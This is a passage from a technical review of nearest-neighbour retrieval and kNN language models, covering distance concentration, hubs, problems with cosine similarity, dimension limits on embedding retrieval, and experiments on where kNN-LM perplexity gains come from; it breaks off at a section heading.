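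Irrelevant features and a poor choice of distance can harm an explanation much more than a prediction. Suppose each of 1,024 neighbours independently has a 55% chance of carrying the right label. Their majority is then right more than 99% of the time, but the single nearest neighbour, which a user would look at first, has the wrong label 45% of the time. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the neighbours shown to the user are good precedents.

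### When all distances become nearly equal

The same arithmetic also makes the nearest and farthest points almost equally far away in high dimensions, an effect called distance concentration. For two random points with $m$ standard normal coordinates, the average distance grows like $\sqrt{2m}$, but the standard deviation stays close to 1. In two dimensions, distances average about 1.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. In 1,000 dimensions, they average about 44.7, and the standard deviation is still only about 1.

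Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved it under much weaker assumptions than independent coordinates. Take a fixed number of data points, drawn independently from one distribution, and a query drawn independently of them. Let $r_m$ be the distance between the query and a data point in $m$ dimensions, and let $p$ be any positive constant. If

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\text{Var}\!\left(\frac{r_m^{\,p}}{E[r_m^{\,p}]}\right)=0$$

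then for every $\varepsilon>0$ the probability that the farthest point is at most $(1+\varepsilon)$ times as far away as the nearest one approaches 1. In words, if the spread of distances becomes negligible compared with their average size, the contrast between near and far disappears. The condition can hold even when every coordinate is correlated with every other. In simulations on synthetic data, Beyer and colleagues saw the effect with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

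The paper also describes cases where the condition fails. If all the coordinates are copies of one another, the points lie on a line, and adding dimensions changes nothing. So the number of coordinates matters less than how many independent ways the data can vary. The condition can also fail if the query nearly matches a stored point or falls inside a tight cluster. In a cluster, distances separate members from non-members, but the order among the members quickly becomes meaningless. A good text representation should resemble the cluster case, since training pushes contexts with similar continuations together. If it does, the neighbours may be informative as a group, while the choice of the single nearest one is close to arbitrary.

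Concentration alone does not put the wrong item first. Adding the same constant to every squared distance reduces the relative contrast but does not change the ranking or the kNN-LM's weights, which depend only on differences between squared distances. But those differences grow with $\sqrt{m}$ even as the relative contrast shrinks. In the example with 100 irrelevant coordinates, a gap of 35 between two squared distances would be ordinary, and the kNN-LM's formula would give the nearer entry $e^{35}$ times the weight of the other. Nearly all the retrieved probability could then go to one entry that was close by luck, so a lopsided set of weights does not show that the match is good.

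Lopez Fune (2026) derives a similar result for cosine similarity in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*. The cosine between two independent random vectors with mean zero shrinks towards 0 at the rate $1/\sqrt{m}$, and the gap between the best and second-best candidate tends to shrink with it. A small change, such as splitting a document at a different place, can then reverse their order. The experiments used only synthetic points, 500 at a time in up to 10,000 dimensions, so they do not show how often this happens in trained retrievers.

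### Hubs

High-dimensional data often contain hubs, which are points that appear among the nearest neighbours of very many others and can therefore spread their labels too widely. The standard study of hubness, by Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), treats it as an aspect of the curse of dimensionality distinct from distance concentration. *scikit-hubness* (2019), a paper on software for measuring and reducing hubness, also describes antihubs, which are never among the nearest neighbours of any other point, so their labels have no effect.

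A main cause is that points near the centre of the data are closer, on average, to other points. In the example above, the squared distance from a random query to a candidate $a$ averages $m+\|a\|^2$ over the irrelevant coordinates, so candidates with shorter vectors tend to be closer. The difference between two candidates' squared distances has variance $12m$, of which $4m$ comes from their lengths alone. This third of the noise is the same for all queries, so it favours the same entries each time.

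Scaling vectors to length one removes that advantage, but hubs also occur in systems that search trained representations. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) counted how often each video was retrieved on MSR-VTT, a benchmark for finding videos from text descriptions. All the models examined, including CE, MMT and CLIP2Video, retrieved a few videos extremely often and never retrieved others.

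*Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) describes two kinds of remedy for hubs, the entries that are retrieved for many unrelated queries. One spreads the data more evenly around the centre, and the other adjusts each item's score to offset how often it is retrieved in general. Hubs can also be useful. In *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024), they speed up searches that move through a graph from neighbour to neighbour. But they make poor explanations, because a reader learns little about a query from an example that is also retrieved for thousands of unrelated ones. A developer can find hubs with little computation by counting how often each entry is retrieved.

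### What carries over to learned vectors

The coordinates of a trained representation are neither independent nor equally spread, so the formulas above do not apply to it directly. The unequal spread causes the same problem as a single badly scaled feature.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined four language models with 768-coordinate vectors: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Cosine is a sum over coordinates, so they could calculate how much each coordinate contributed for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In GPT-2's final layer, the average cosine between random tokens was 0.885, and three coordinates accounted for 97% of it. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99%.

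In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, a few coordinates account for most of the variation in cosine similarity, not just its average level. If these coordinates had large constant values, they would inflate every cosine equally and leave the ranking mostly intact. To test for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant coordinates and measured how much of the variance in the original similarities the remaining ones explained. The remaining coordinates explained only 23% after three were removed from GPT-2's final layer, and 3% after one was removed from XLNet's. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance.

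Timkey and van Schijndel then set individual coordinates to zero and measured the change in each model's predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect on the output. These coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to whether a token came first in the input. Two contexts in such a model could therefore be neighbours because of punctuation or position, which the model barely used in making its prediction. Those neighbours would not faithfully explain the prediction.

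These are old models, and the result may not extend to retrievers whose training directly shapes the cosine. The same caution applies to a finding about word frequency in BERT. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression in which the cosine between two uses of a word in the same sense falls by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubles. The cosine would therefore be about 0.1 lower for a word a thousand times as common, even though the two uses still share a meaning.

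Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, make a more basic objection, that training may not determine the cosine at all. They consider recommender models that predict whether a user will like an item from the inner product of a user vector and an item vector. In such a model, the items (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every item by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every user by 10 leaves every prediction the same, because the two changes cancel. But the items are now (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. Doing the same to the second coordinate instead would make the cosine −0.98.

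The penalty used to keep the model simple determines whether training leaves this freedom open. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of vectors, any such rescaling is an equally good solution. Steck and colleagues show that in one extreme case, every item can have a cosine of 0 with every other item. If the penalty applies to the two sets separately, as in ordinary weight decay, the cosines are unique but still not guaranteed to match similarity in meaning.

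Their proof covers linear models only, and they merely expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. A language model's last step does have the same structure, however. It computes its scores as $Wz$, where $z$ is the context's final vector, and for any invertible matrix $R$

$$Wz=(WR^{-1})(Rz)$$

Replacing $z$ with $Rz$ and adjusting $W$ to match leaves every prediction unchanged but can change the relative distances between contexts, including Euclidean distances. Weight decay and normalisation layers restrict this freedom in practice. Still, good next-word prediction does not establish that distances between contexts are informative, so this needs a separate test. The choice of measure also needs its own test when researchers use closeness to attribute outputs to training examples, a use covered in a later section.

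### Standardising, whitening and learning a metric

Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so no coordinate dominates through scale alone. Whitening also removes correlations between coordinates, so ten near-copies of one feature no longer count ten times. It replaces $x$ with $\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix.

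Timkey and van Schijndel compared standardising with several alternatives on four datasets of human judgements of word similarity. Standardising worked best, improving agreement with the human judgements in every layer of the four models except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates still varied far more than the rest.

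Neither standardising nor whitening accounts for which features matter. The 100 irrelevant coordinates in the derivation above already had mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation, so either method would leave them unchanged, and the right candidate would still come first only 55% of the time. Whitening can even make retrieval worse by enlarging directions that barely vary and contain mostly noise.

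Finding out which features matter takes labels. Metric learning replaces the plain squared distance with

$$(q-x)^\top M\,(q-x)$$

and chooses the matrix $M$ so that examples with the same label end up close together and examples with different labels far apart. If $M$ is diagonal, its entries are simply weights on the features. Given reliable labels, the method can discover that the second coordinate in the earlier example deserves a weight near zero. Retrievers go through a more flexible version of the same process, in which training moves a whole network's query vectors towards the vectors of the documents marked as relevant.

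The method works only as well as its labels allow. Suppose that in a set of film reviews, 80% of the positive ones and 20% of the negative ones contain praise words, while 90% of the positive ones and 10% of the negative ones name a famous director. A simple learner weights each feature by the rate at which it differs between reviews with different labels, minus the rate at which it differs between reviews with the same label. This gives the director's name a weight of 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 and praise words a weight of 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36.

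The new review "Spielberg's new film is dull" names a famous director and contains no praise. A stored positive review that also names one differs from it only in containing praise, so its distance is 0.36. A stored negative review with no praise differs only in not naming a famous director, and its distance is 0.64. The positive review is nearer, so the system wrongly labels the new review positive. With the equal weights used before learning, the two stored reviews would have tied.

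More reviews of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.64 more precise. A set of reviews in which the director's name occurs equally often under both labels would instead bring its weight to zero. A developer must already suspect the name to collect such a set, which takes the knowledge of the subject that Eisenstein called for.

### Limits on retrieval with a single vector

Recent theory asks what a retriever could achieve even with ideal vectors. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, suppose that any set of $k$ documents out of $n$ might be the right answer to some query. All vectors have length one, and each right document must outscore every wrong one by at least $2\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the margin. They prove that the number of dimensions $D$ must satisfy

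$$D \ge \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof is a packing argument. Two different answer sets need different queries, because some pair of documents must appear in opposite orders. Two vectors of length one are at most 2 apart, so reversing a gap of $2\gamma$ requires the queries to be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the queries therefore cannot overlap, and a ball of radius $1+\gamma$ can contain at most $(1+1/\gamma)^D$ of them. For a million documents and a margin of 0.1, the bound requires at least 12 dimensions for pairs, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000.

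Weller and colleagues read these numbers as a fundamental limit, since the largest vectors in research have about 4,096 dimensions. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* They show that for sets of size $k$ from a collection of size $n$, the best possible margin is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$ in any number of dimensions. Approaching that margin requires only a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$, which is also sufficient, so for a fixed $k$ the requirement grows with the logarithm of the collection's size. For sets of 100, the best margin is about 0.05. The figures of 425 and 3,296 are lower bounds for a margin of 0.1, which sets of that size can't reach in any number of dimensions.

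If the margin only has to be positive, $2k+1$ dimensions are enough for a collection of any size. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) describes Gale's classical construction, which is behind results of this kind. The construction places document $i$ at $(t_i, t_i^2, \dots, t_i^{2k})$, with a different number $t_i$ for each document. A query then scores document $i$ by the value of a polynomial of degree $2k$ at $t_i$. For any chosen $k$ documents, the polynomial $-\prod_j (t-t_j)^2$ is zero at those documents and negative at all the others. This polynomial is a valid query up to a constant, which does not affect the ranking. The margins can be tiny, so a very small error in a vector could change the results.

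Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short descriptions of people's tastes and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?", each with two right answers from a pool of 46 people. Leading single-vector models of 2025, including Gemini Embeddings and Qwen3 Embeddings, struggled to find even 20% of the right documents in their top 100. BM25, which matches words, came close to a perfect score, but its advantage depended on the queries and documents using the same words. When the researchers replaced the items in a 46-document version with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while Qwen3's fell by 39%.

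Dimension does not explain the low scores on LIMIT. When Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly on the answers, with no language involved, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46-document version. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) also notes that their theorem does not imply that LIMIT itself needs a large dimension.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (October 2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, traced the difficulty to the query encoder, the network that turns a query into a vector. They kept the document vectors fixed and, for each query, calculated a vector that ranked the right documents as high as possible. These calculated vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents on nearly all of 20 datasets, whether the document vectors came from DistilBERT, a small 2019 model, or the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-4B. The models' own query vectors rarely retrieved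 more than 50%.

The 95% is a generous upper limit, because the calculation uses the right answers. If a query has only one right document and all vectors have length one, the document's own vector is a perfect query. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that share few keywords with their answers, the Qwen3 encoder after further training recovered 98% of the right documents for training queries but only 25% for new ones. The learned measure of closeness fitted the examples without capturing what made the documents relevant. Wikum and colleagues also prove that for one artificial task, a small network could encode every query perfectly, but any method that learns only from averages over the training data would need exponentially many such averages to beat chance. A method that looks at individual examples can solve the same task quickly, so the proof does not rule out better training.

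GTE-ModernColBERT stores one vector per token. It matches each query token with the most similar token in the document and adds up the similarities. After training, it recovered 99.8% of the right documents for new queries on the LIMIT benchmark, compared with 6.8% for Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Its scores are also easier to interpret, because a reader can see which pairs of tokens produced them.

Adding dimensions would not remove every limit on single vectors. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) proves a trade-off between treating paraphrases alike and distinguishing texts whose parts have swapped places, and this trade-off does not depend on dimension. "The dog bit the man" should be close to "the man was bitten by the dog" and far from "the man bit the dog", even though it shares more words with the latter.

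## Where the nearest-neighbour language model's gains come from

The kNN-LM lowers perplexity, but that alone does not show that the stored examples cause the improvement. To find the source of the gain, researchers have changed one part of the system at a time, such as the layer that supplies the keys or the accuracy of the search. Others tested the same system on other tasks, where the gain often disappeared.

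### Perplexity with and without the lookup

In their 2019 experiments, Khandelwal and colleagues varied both the text the network trained on and the text in the datastore. All the networks had the same design, with 247 million parameters.

| Training text | Datastore | Test text | Perplexity alone | With lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | the same text | WikiText-103 | 18.65 | 16.12 |
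| Books | the same text | Books | 11.89 | 10.89 |
| 100 million tokens of Wikipedia | 2.87 billion tokens of Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 19.59 | 13.73 |
| 2.87 billion tokens of Wikipedia | Books | Books | 34.84 | 20.47 |

The network reached only 15.17 when trained on all 2.87 billion tokens of Wikipedia, so for a network this small, looking text up worked better than training on it. In the last row, a datastore on the right subject gives a large gain, but the result is still far behind the 11.89 of a network trained on books.

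In the first two rows, the datastore contains only text that the network has already trained on, but memorising that text is not enough to match the datastore's gains. Khandelwal and colleagues tested this by training a second network without dropout, a technique that discourages memorising by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. The second network learned to predict every word of its training text. Mixing its predictions with the original network's lowered validation perplexity by only 0.1, while the datastore lowered it by 1.9.

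### The layer that supplies the key

*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (Xu, Alon and Neubig, 2023) examines the system's components using a 268-million-parameter network trained on WikiText-103, with a perplexity of 21.75. The network's last layer has an attention block, which gathers information from earlier words, and a feed-forward block, which turns the result into the vector used to predict the next word. Either block's output can serve as the retrieval key.

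| Key | Squared Euclidean distance | Inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 19.17 | 19.10 |
| Feed-forward output | 20.73 | 21.10 |

Moving the key from the attention output to the feed-forward output removed more than half of the gain. Khandelwal and colleagues had found the same effect in 2019. Keys from before the feed-forward block lowered their validation perplexity from 17.96 to 16.06, while keys from the network's final output lowered it only to 17.07. The worst combination in the table, feed-forward output with inner product, is also the one the network uses to predict words. Xu and colleagues concluded that the lookup helps most when it uses a different view of the context from the network's own.

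Other work suggests that part of the gain does not depend on stored examples. Xu and colleagues removed the datastore, which had nearly 150 million entries, and trained a single vector for each of the 33,000 tokens in the vocabulary to predict the next token from the attention output. Mixing these predictions with the language model's own lowered perplexity to 20.35, about 55% of the full gain by their count. In *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023) replaced the lookup with a small neural network trained to map keys to values. On WikiText, this lowered perplexity from 20.13 to 18.68, compared with 16.92 for the actual lookup.

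These replacements may improve perplexity in a different way from the neighbours, so the 55% does not measure how much the examples contribute. Still, it makes an improvement in perplexity weak evidence that the examples shown to a reader mattered. The rest of the gain seems to need the datastore. Xu and colleagues tried up to nine trained vectors per token and saw no consistent benefit, but perplexity fell almost linearly as they enlarged the datastore from 5% to 100% of the training text.

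Another suspected reason for the gains was that the network's last layer could not express the probabilities that the lookup produces. Chiang and colleagues tested this by searching for vectors that would make the trained last layer approximate the kNN-LM's predictions. The vectors they found gave a perplexity of 16.76. The last layer can therefore produce the better predictions, but the earlier layers do not give it the right vectors, and they could not explain why.

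### Distance and temperature

Khandelwal and colleagues chose Euclidean distance over inner product after preliminary experiments, but gave no figures for them. In the 2023 table, inner product gives a perplexity 0.08 better with one key, and Euclidean distance gives one 0.37 better with the other. The choice therefore makes little difference to average perplexity with a good key, though it can change which neighbours a reader sees.

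A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, has a more visible effect on the trace. The model divides each distance by $\tau$ before taking the exponential, so an entry at distance $d$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp(-d/\tau)$. A low temperature concentrates the weight on the nearest entries, and raising it spreads the weight out. The three neighbours from the earlier Canberra example, at distances 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, would share the weight as follows.

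| Stored context | Next word | $\tau$ = 0.5 | $\tau$ = 1 | $\tau$ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament meets in the Australian capital, | Canberra | 67% | 51% | 37% |
| The largest city in Australia is | Sydney | 24% | 31% | 33% |
| The Australian War Memorial stands in | Canberra | 9% | 19% | 30% |

The Parliament sentence looks like the main reason for the answer at the lowest temperature, but like one of three equal reasons at the highest. The trace is exact at all three temperatures. Developers choose the temperature to minimise average perplexity, so a neighbour's apparent importance depends partly on a setting unrelated to the case at hand. Xu and colleagues found that tuning the temperature improved perplexity by up to 3.7%. The original 2019 set-up had hidden the temperature's importance because the default of 1 happened to be nearly ideal there.

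### Approximate and exact search

The usual search software may miss some of the true nearest neighbours, and it estimates distances from compressed keys. Xu and colleagues found that, surprisingly, removing these approximations raised perplexity. It was 19.17 with both approximations, 19.67 with exact distances for the same neighbours, and 19.74 with exact distances and the true nearest neighbours.

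Part of this was due to temperature. With the temperature tuned on the full datastore, exact distances gave better results than estimated ones. This agrees with Khandelwal and colleagues, who had lowered perplexity from 16.5 to 16.06 by computing distances from uncompressed keys. But even at the best temperature, the true nearest neighbours gave slightly worse predictions than the approximate ones.

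Xu and colleagues think the imprecision of approximate search prevents overfitting, since the datastore and the network share the same training text. Approximate search helped more with long words and with words that occur in many different contexts, while predictable words such as "Francisco" (which mostly follows "San") did better with exact search. The effect is small, but a developer who switched to exact search to show readers the true nearest neighbours would be showing them entries that are slightly less useful for predicting the word.

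### Correcting distances with document structure

Two stored contexts can be equally far from the query even though one comes from a similar article and the other from an unrelated one. Xu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Capturing Structural Locality in Non-parametric Language Models*, used this information to correct the distances. On Wikipedia, they sorted neighbours into four groups, according to whether the neighbour's article shared a category with the query's article, whether the two sections had the same title, both or neither. On a collection of Java programs, they distinguished neighbours from the same subdirectory, the same project or a different project. Each group $l$ got its own correction:

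$$d' = w_l\, d + b_l$$

The method has only seven adjustable numbers for Wikipedia and five for Java, which they fitted on validation text.

| Test text | Network alone | With lookup | With corrected distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 23.73 | 19.94 | 19.16 |
| Java programs | 3.07 | 2.18 | 2.13 |

One test context ended with a storm-forecasting group that "raised their", and the next word was "forecast". Under the original distances, a sentence from the forecast section of another article on a Pacific typhoon season had 5.4% of the vote and continued with "forecast", while a sentence about a tsunami centre that "upgraded their" had 4.9% and continued with "warning". After the correction, the first had 19% and the second 3.6%. Both neighbours had been close because their phrasing was similar to the test context, but only the first was about the same subject.

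The WikiText-103 perplexities are not comparable with those from 2019, because this team scored each article section separately and added other validation and test text to the datastore. The weights $w_l$ also rescale all distances, much like a temperature. For Java, the fitted weights were between 0.02 and 0.04, so some of the improvement there may come from the rescaling rather than from document structure.

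The uncorrected distances give more direct evidence. At the same distance from the query, Wikipedia neighbours from articles in the same category supplied the right next word more often than neighbours from unrelated articles. At the smallest distances, where the match should be almost perfect, closer Wikipedia neighbours were not reliably more accurate, so a very short distance does not guarantee that a neighbour is a good precedent.

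### Irrelevant details in the training text

Chiang and colleagues created a dataset called Macondo to study facts that always appear in training with an irrelevant detail. They invented 500 villagers with one to five children each and wrote training sentences such as "Sal Gougis, who used to live in Chichester, is the parent of Montgomery". The detail varied from sentence to sentence and might be a birth year, a university or an employer. The test sentences, such as "Sal Gougis is the parent of", left it out. A perfect model would divide the probability equally among the villager's children.

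They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, on these sentences and averaged the results of five runs. The network alone did best after 4,000 training steps. At that point, the geometric mean probability of a correct name was about 6%, and the lookup raised it to about 8%. A perfect model would have reached 38%. The lookup raised the average at every checkpoint, but it didn't help every group. For villagers with one child, it lowered the probability from 39% to 34% at 4,000 steps.

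Results with Mistral-7B-v0.1, a 2023 model, were similar. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed to answer correctly without the irrelevant detail, so the problem persists in a larger model. Chiang and colleagues did not report a version of that model with a lookup, so their results do not show whether retrieval solves the problem there.

The lookup had done better than the small network on WikiText, but on Macondo the small network, trained on the same keys and values, lowered the language model's perplexity from 19.66 to 10.76, while the lookup lowered it only to 17.69. So the vectors in the datastore contained the information needed to ignore the irrelevant detail, but voting among the nearest ones made poor use of it.

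An earlier draft describes an easier test in which the stored and test sentences were identical. A kNN-LM gave the children's names a high probability even with part of the network still at its random starting values. This makes sense because the same text produces the same vector whatever the weights are, so the nearest neighbour is an exact copy. A lookup can therefore retrieve a fact correctly even if the network hasn't learned what the sentence means.

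### Lower perplexity, fewer right answers

In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2025) asked whether better perplexity leads to better answers. They added nearest-neighbour lookups to Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Their main datastore, Wiki, had 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news, and product and film reviews, and almost three-quarters of the tokens came from news. They tuned the interpolation weight, the number of neighbours and the temperature for perplexity, and used the same settings for every task.

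| Test (network alone → with Wiki datastore) | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, perplexity | 10.63 → 9.74 | 9.70 → 9.32 | 9.72 → 9.29 |
| The same without overlapping documents | 13.63 → 13.45 | 13.50 → 13.16 | 12.58 → 12.72 |
| Sentiment of customer reviews | 74.55 → 76.95 | 79.10 → 80.45 | 81.90 → 82.15 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 14.83 → 12.05 | 45.72 → 44.28 | 36.30 → 36.45 |
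| ARC-Challenge, school science | 41.81 → 38.31 | 44.88 → 43.94 | 46.42 → 46.16 |
| Natural Questions, factual questions | 23.18 → 22.53 | 23.64 → 24.00 | 20.63 → 20.58 |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine two facts | 22.72 → 22.53 | 25.14 → 24.48 | 20.96 → 20.80 |

With Llama-2-7B, perplexity improved by 8% while the GSM8K score fell by nearly a fifth. Most of the other changes were small, and a few went the other way, but the losses on reasoning tasks as a group were statistically significant (p = 0.0007). Tasks that mostly need pattern matching, such as judging sentiment, improved slightly (p = 0.036). With a second datastore, built from 200 million tokens of mathematics textbooks, the change on those tasks was not significant (p = 0.66), and Llama-2-7B's GSM8K score still fell, to 13.48.

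For the second row of the table, Geng and colleagues removed every test document that shared a sequence of eight words or tokens with a document in the datastore. Llama-2-7B's perplexity gain shrank from 0.89 to 0.18. They write that the kNN-LMs still did better, but in their figures Mistral-7B did slightly worse with the lookup than without it. The filter leaves a harder set of documents, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. Even so, a large part of the original gain seems to have come from documents that repeated text in the datastore.

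The lookup also helps less as networks improve. In the 2023 experiments, it cut the perplexity of the 82-million-parameter DistilGPT2 by 19%, from 18.25 to 14.84, and that of the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 large by 8%, from 10.56 to 9.76. For Llama-3-8B, it cut perplexity by only 4%. Geng and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for larger models, and none of the networks in these experiments is newer than Llama-3-8B. The trend suggests that models from 2025 and 2026 would gain even less, but only a direct test could confirm this.

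### How both results can hold

Geng and colleagues say that kNN-LMs are insensitive to meaning and easily distracted by irrelevant tokens. But on Macondo, retrieval helped precisely when the training text was full of irrelevant details.

One likely reason is that every stored Macondo sentence contains a detail that the query lacks, and its absence increases the query's distance from each one by a roughly similar amount. As the previous section showed, adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the ranking unchanged. The villager's name therefore still separates right entries from wrong ones, and the stored next word is the answer. In a datastore of 610 million tokens, irrelevant features differ from entry to entry and can determine which entries rank first.

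Geng and colleagues give the example question "who is the largest supermarket chain in the uk?" The network alone correctly answered Tesco. One of the retrieved contexts ended in "Supermarket giant" and was followed by "Asda", and the kNN-LM answered Asda. The name of a British supermarket fits after both contexts, but only the question is about the largest one. For "who is older, Annie Morton or Terry Richardson?", the neighbours included news items about the director Terry Gilliam, and the kNN-LM answered "Terry Gilliam".

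The claim about meaning rests entirely on these examples, which come from the appendix. Geng and colleagues looked for patterns in individual failures but did not run a controlled test, such as changing "largest" to "smallest" in many questions and checking whether the neighbours changed. For each failure they print only three of the 1,600 or 2,048 neighbours used for the prediction. The examples show that neighbours sometimes match the kind of word required but miss the fact, though they don't show how often this happens. Khandelwal and colleagues, by contrast, had chosen examples where the neighbours predicted much better than the network. In one, about a singer's performance in an opera by Bizet, the neighbours alone gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.62, while the network alone gave it 0.17.

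The two groups also measured different things. Chiang and colleagues measured the probability of the right name, which can rise from 6% to 8% without the name becoming the top choice. Geng and colleagues mostly counted right answers, and that count rises only if the top choice changes.

A correct answer may not come from good neighbours either. In the August 2024 version, Geng and colleagues describe a positive sentence that Llama-2 had labelled negative. A lookup in the mathematics textbooks corrected the label, but the retrieved contexts were unrelated to the sentence, and their next words happened to be positive. Geng and colleagues conclude in that version that correct answers often result from spurious correlations, a statement missing from the conclusion of the 2025 version. One example is weak support for "often", but it shows that the neighbours behind a correct answer are not necessarily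 a reasonable explanation for it.

### Relevant neighbours that do not move the answer

A neighbour can also be relevant and have no effect on the answer, because an entry adds probability only to the word that follows its stored context. Geng and colleagues illustrate this with a question about Copsi, an eleventh-century earl of Northumbria, who went to live in a town where two rivers meet. A reader would naturally credit a correct answer to the neighbour stating that York lies at the confluence of the rivers Ouse and Foss. However, that neighbour's context ends "The municipality is the", so it adds no probability to "Ouse". Another neighbour, about a publisher called Two Rivers Press, adds probability to "founded". In the illustration, the neighbours give "founded" a probability of 0.15 and "Ouse" only 0.04.

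Even when a neighbour votes for the right word, the model may not predict it. Geng and colleagues built datastores that included the test questions and their answers, so the right answer was always among the neighbours. The scores for the network alone match those of Llama-3-8B.

| Test | Perplexity alone | With lookup | Score alone | With lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 255.76 | 9.41 | 55.80 | 95.60 |
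| Natural Questions | 112.56 | 8.91 | 23.64 | 46.40 |
| HotpotQA | 158.26 | 8.15 | 25.14 | 49.85 |

They conclude that poor retrieval cannot be the only cause of the failures, and that even perfect retrieval leaves a ceiling on reasoning. There is a simpler possible explanation in the way a kNN-LM mixes probabilities. Suppose the network prefers a wrong word $w$ to the right word $r$. The lookup corrects the answer only if

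$$\lambda\,[p_{\text{kNN}}(r)-p_{\text{kNN}}(w)] > (1-\lambda)\,[p_{\text{LM}}(w)-p_{\text{LM}}(r)]$$

If all the neighbours give the right word, the first bracket is 1, and the right word comes out ahead only if the network's probability for the wrong word exceeds its probability for the right word by less than $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. Geng and colleagues list an interpolation weight of 0.1 for Llama-3-8B, which makes the limit 0.11. If the network gave the wrong word 0.45 and the right word 0.30, the wrong word would therefore still be more probable after interpolation, by 0.41 to 0.37.

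The perplexities fit this explanation. When all the neighbours have the right next word, a weight of 0.1 gives that word a probability of at least 0.1, which limits perplexity to 10. All three perplexities with the lookup are just below 10, which suggests that nearly all the neighbours had the right word and that the small weight limited the gains. OpenbookQA would avoid this limit because it is multiple choice, so the right option only has to score higher than the other options listed, not every word in the vocabulary.

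A larger weight might raise the scores in this artificial test, but it would do harm with an ordinary datastore. When Geng and colleagues searched for the best weight on OpenbookQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA with the Wiki datastore, it was close to zero. The best weight depends on the word. Xu and colleagues calculated in 2023 that perplexity would fall from 19.17 to 14.23 if the system could always choose the better of the network and the neighbours for each word. No real system can do this, because it requires knowing the right word in advance. But the difference shows how much a fixed weight loses by giving good neighbours too little influence on some words and bad ones too much on others.

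Geng and colleagues cite *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023), in which Wang, Song and colleagues found that the lookup helps with only a narrow set of words and becomes less reliable as the model writes longer text. A perplexity test can miss this loss of reliability because it always supplies genuine text as context. When a model writes freely, each search starts from the model's own earlier words, so a wrong word can bring in neighbours that fit the mistake and may appear to support the sentence the model has written.

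## What retrieved examples share with the query

A stored text can be close to a query because the two share words, because they have similar meanings, or for a less obvious reason, such as its length. Reading the neighbours rarely shows which reason applies, so researchers have changed what the search can find, or how it measures closeness, and checked how the predictions changed.

### Long shared word sequences

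In *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) took Khandelwal and colleagues' network and datastore and deleted every stored context that shared a sequence of eight or more words with the test text, removing a 200-token window around each match. They did the same for PG-19, a collection of books, with a network of the same design that they trained on 2,000 of the books.

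| Test text | Perplexity of network alone | With full datastore | With overlapping text deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 18.65 | 16.12 | 18.05 |
| PG-19 | 50.95 | 43.93 | 44.97 |

The gain fell by about three-quarters on Wikipedia text but by only 15% on books. Wikipedia articles repeat one another far more than novels do. The test text stayed the same, unlike in Geng and colleagues' later experiment, so the columns are directly comparable.

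However, the deletion does not fully separate wording from meaning. A passage that repeats eight words of a test article is often about the same subject, so deleting it removes related content along with the shared wording.

Some of the remaining neighbours in the books show how little a close match in wording can guarantee. In a life of Napoleon, theatres "were thronged from pit to gallery". The nearest stored context described another theatre, "crowded from pit to", and its next word was "dome". The sixth nearest, about a storm of feeling that swept "from stall to", had the right word, "gallery". A reader who looked only at the top neighbour would have seen the same setting and nearly the same phrase, with a vote for the wrong word. (Drozdov and colleagues picked this example, so it doesn't show how often that happens.)

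### A weight that depends on the match

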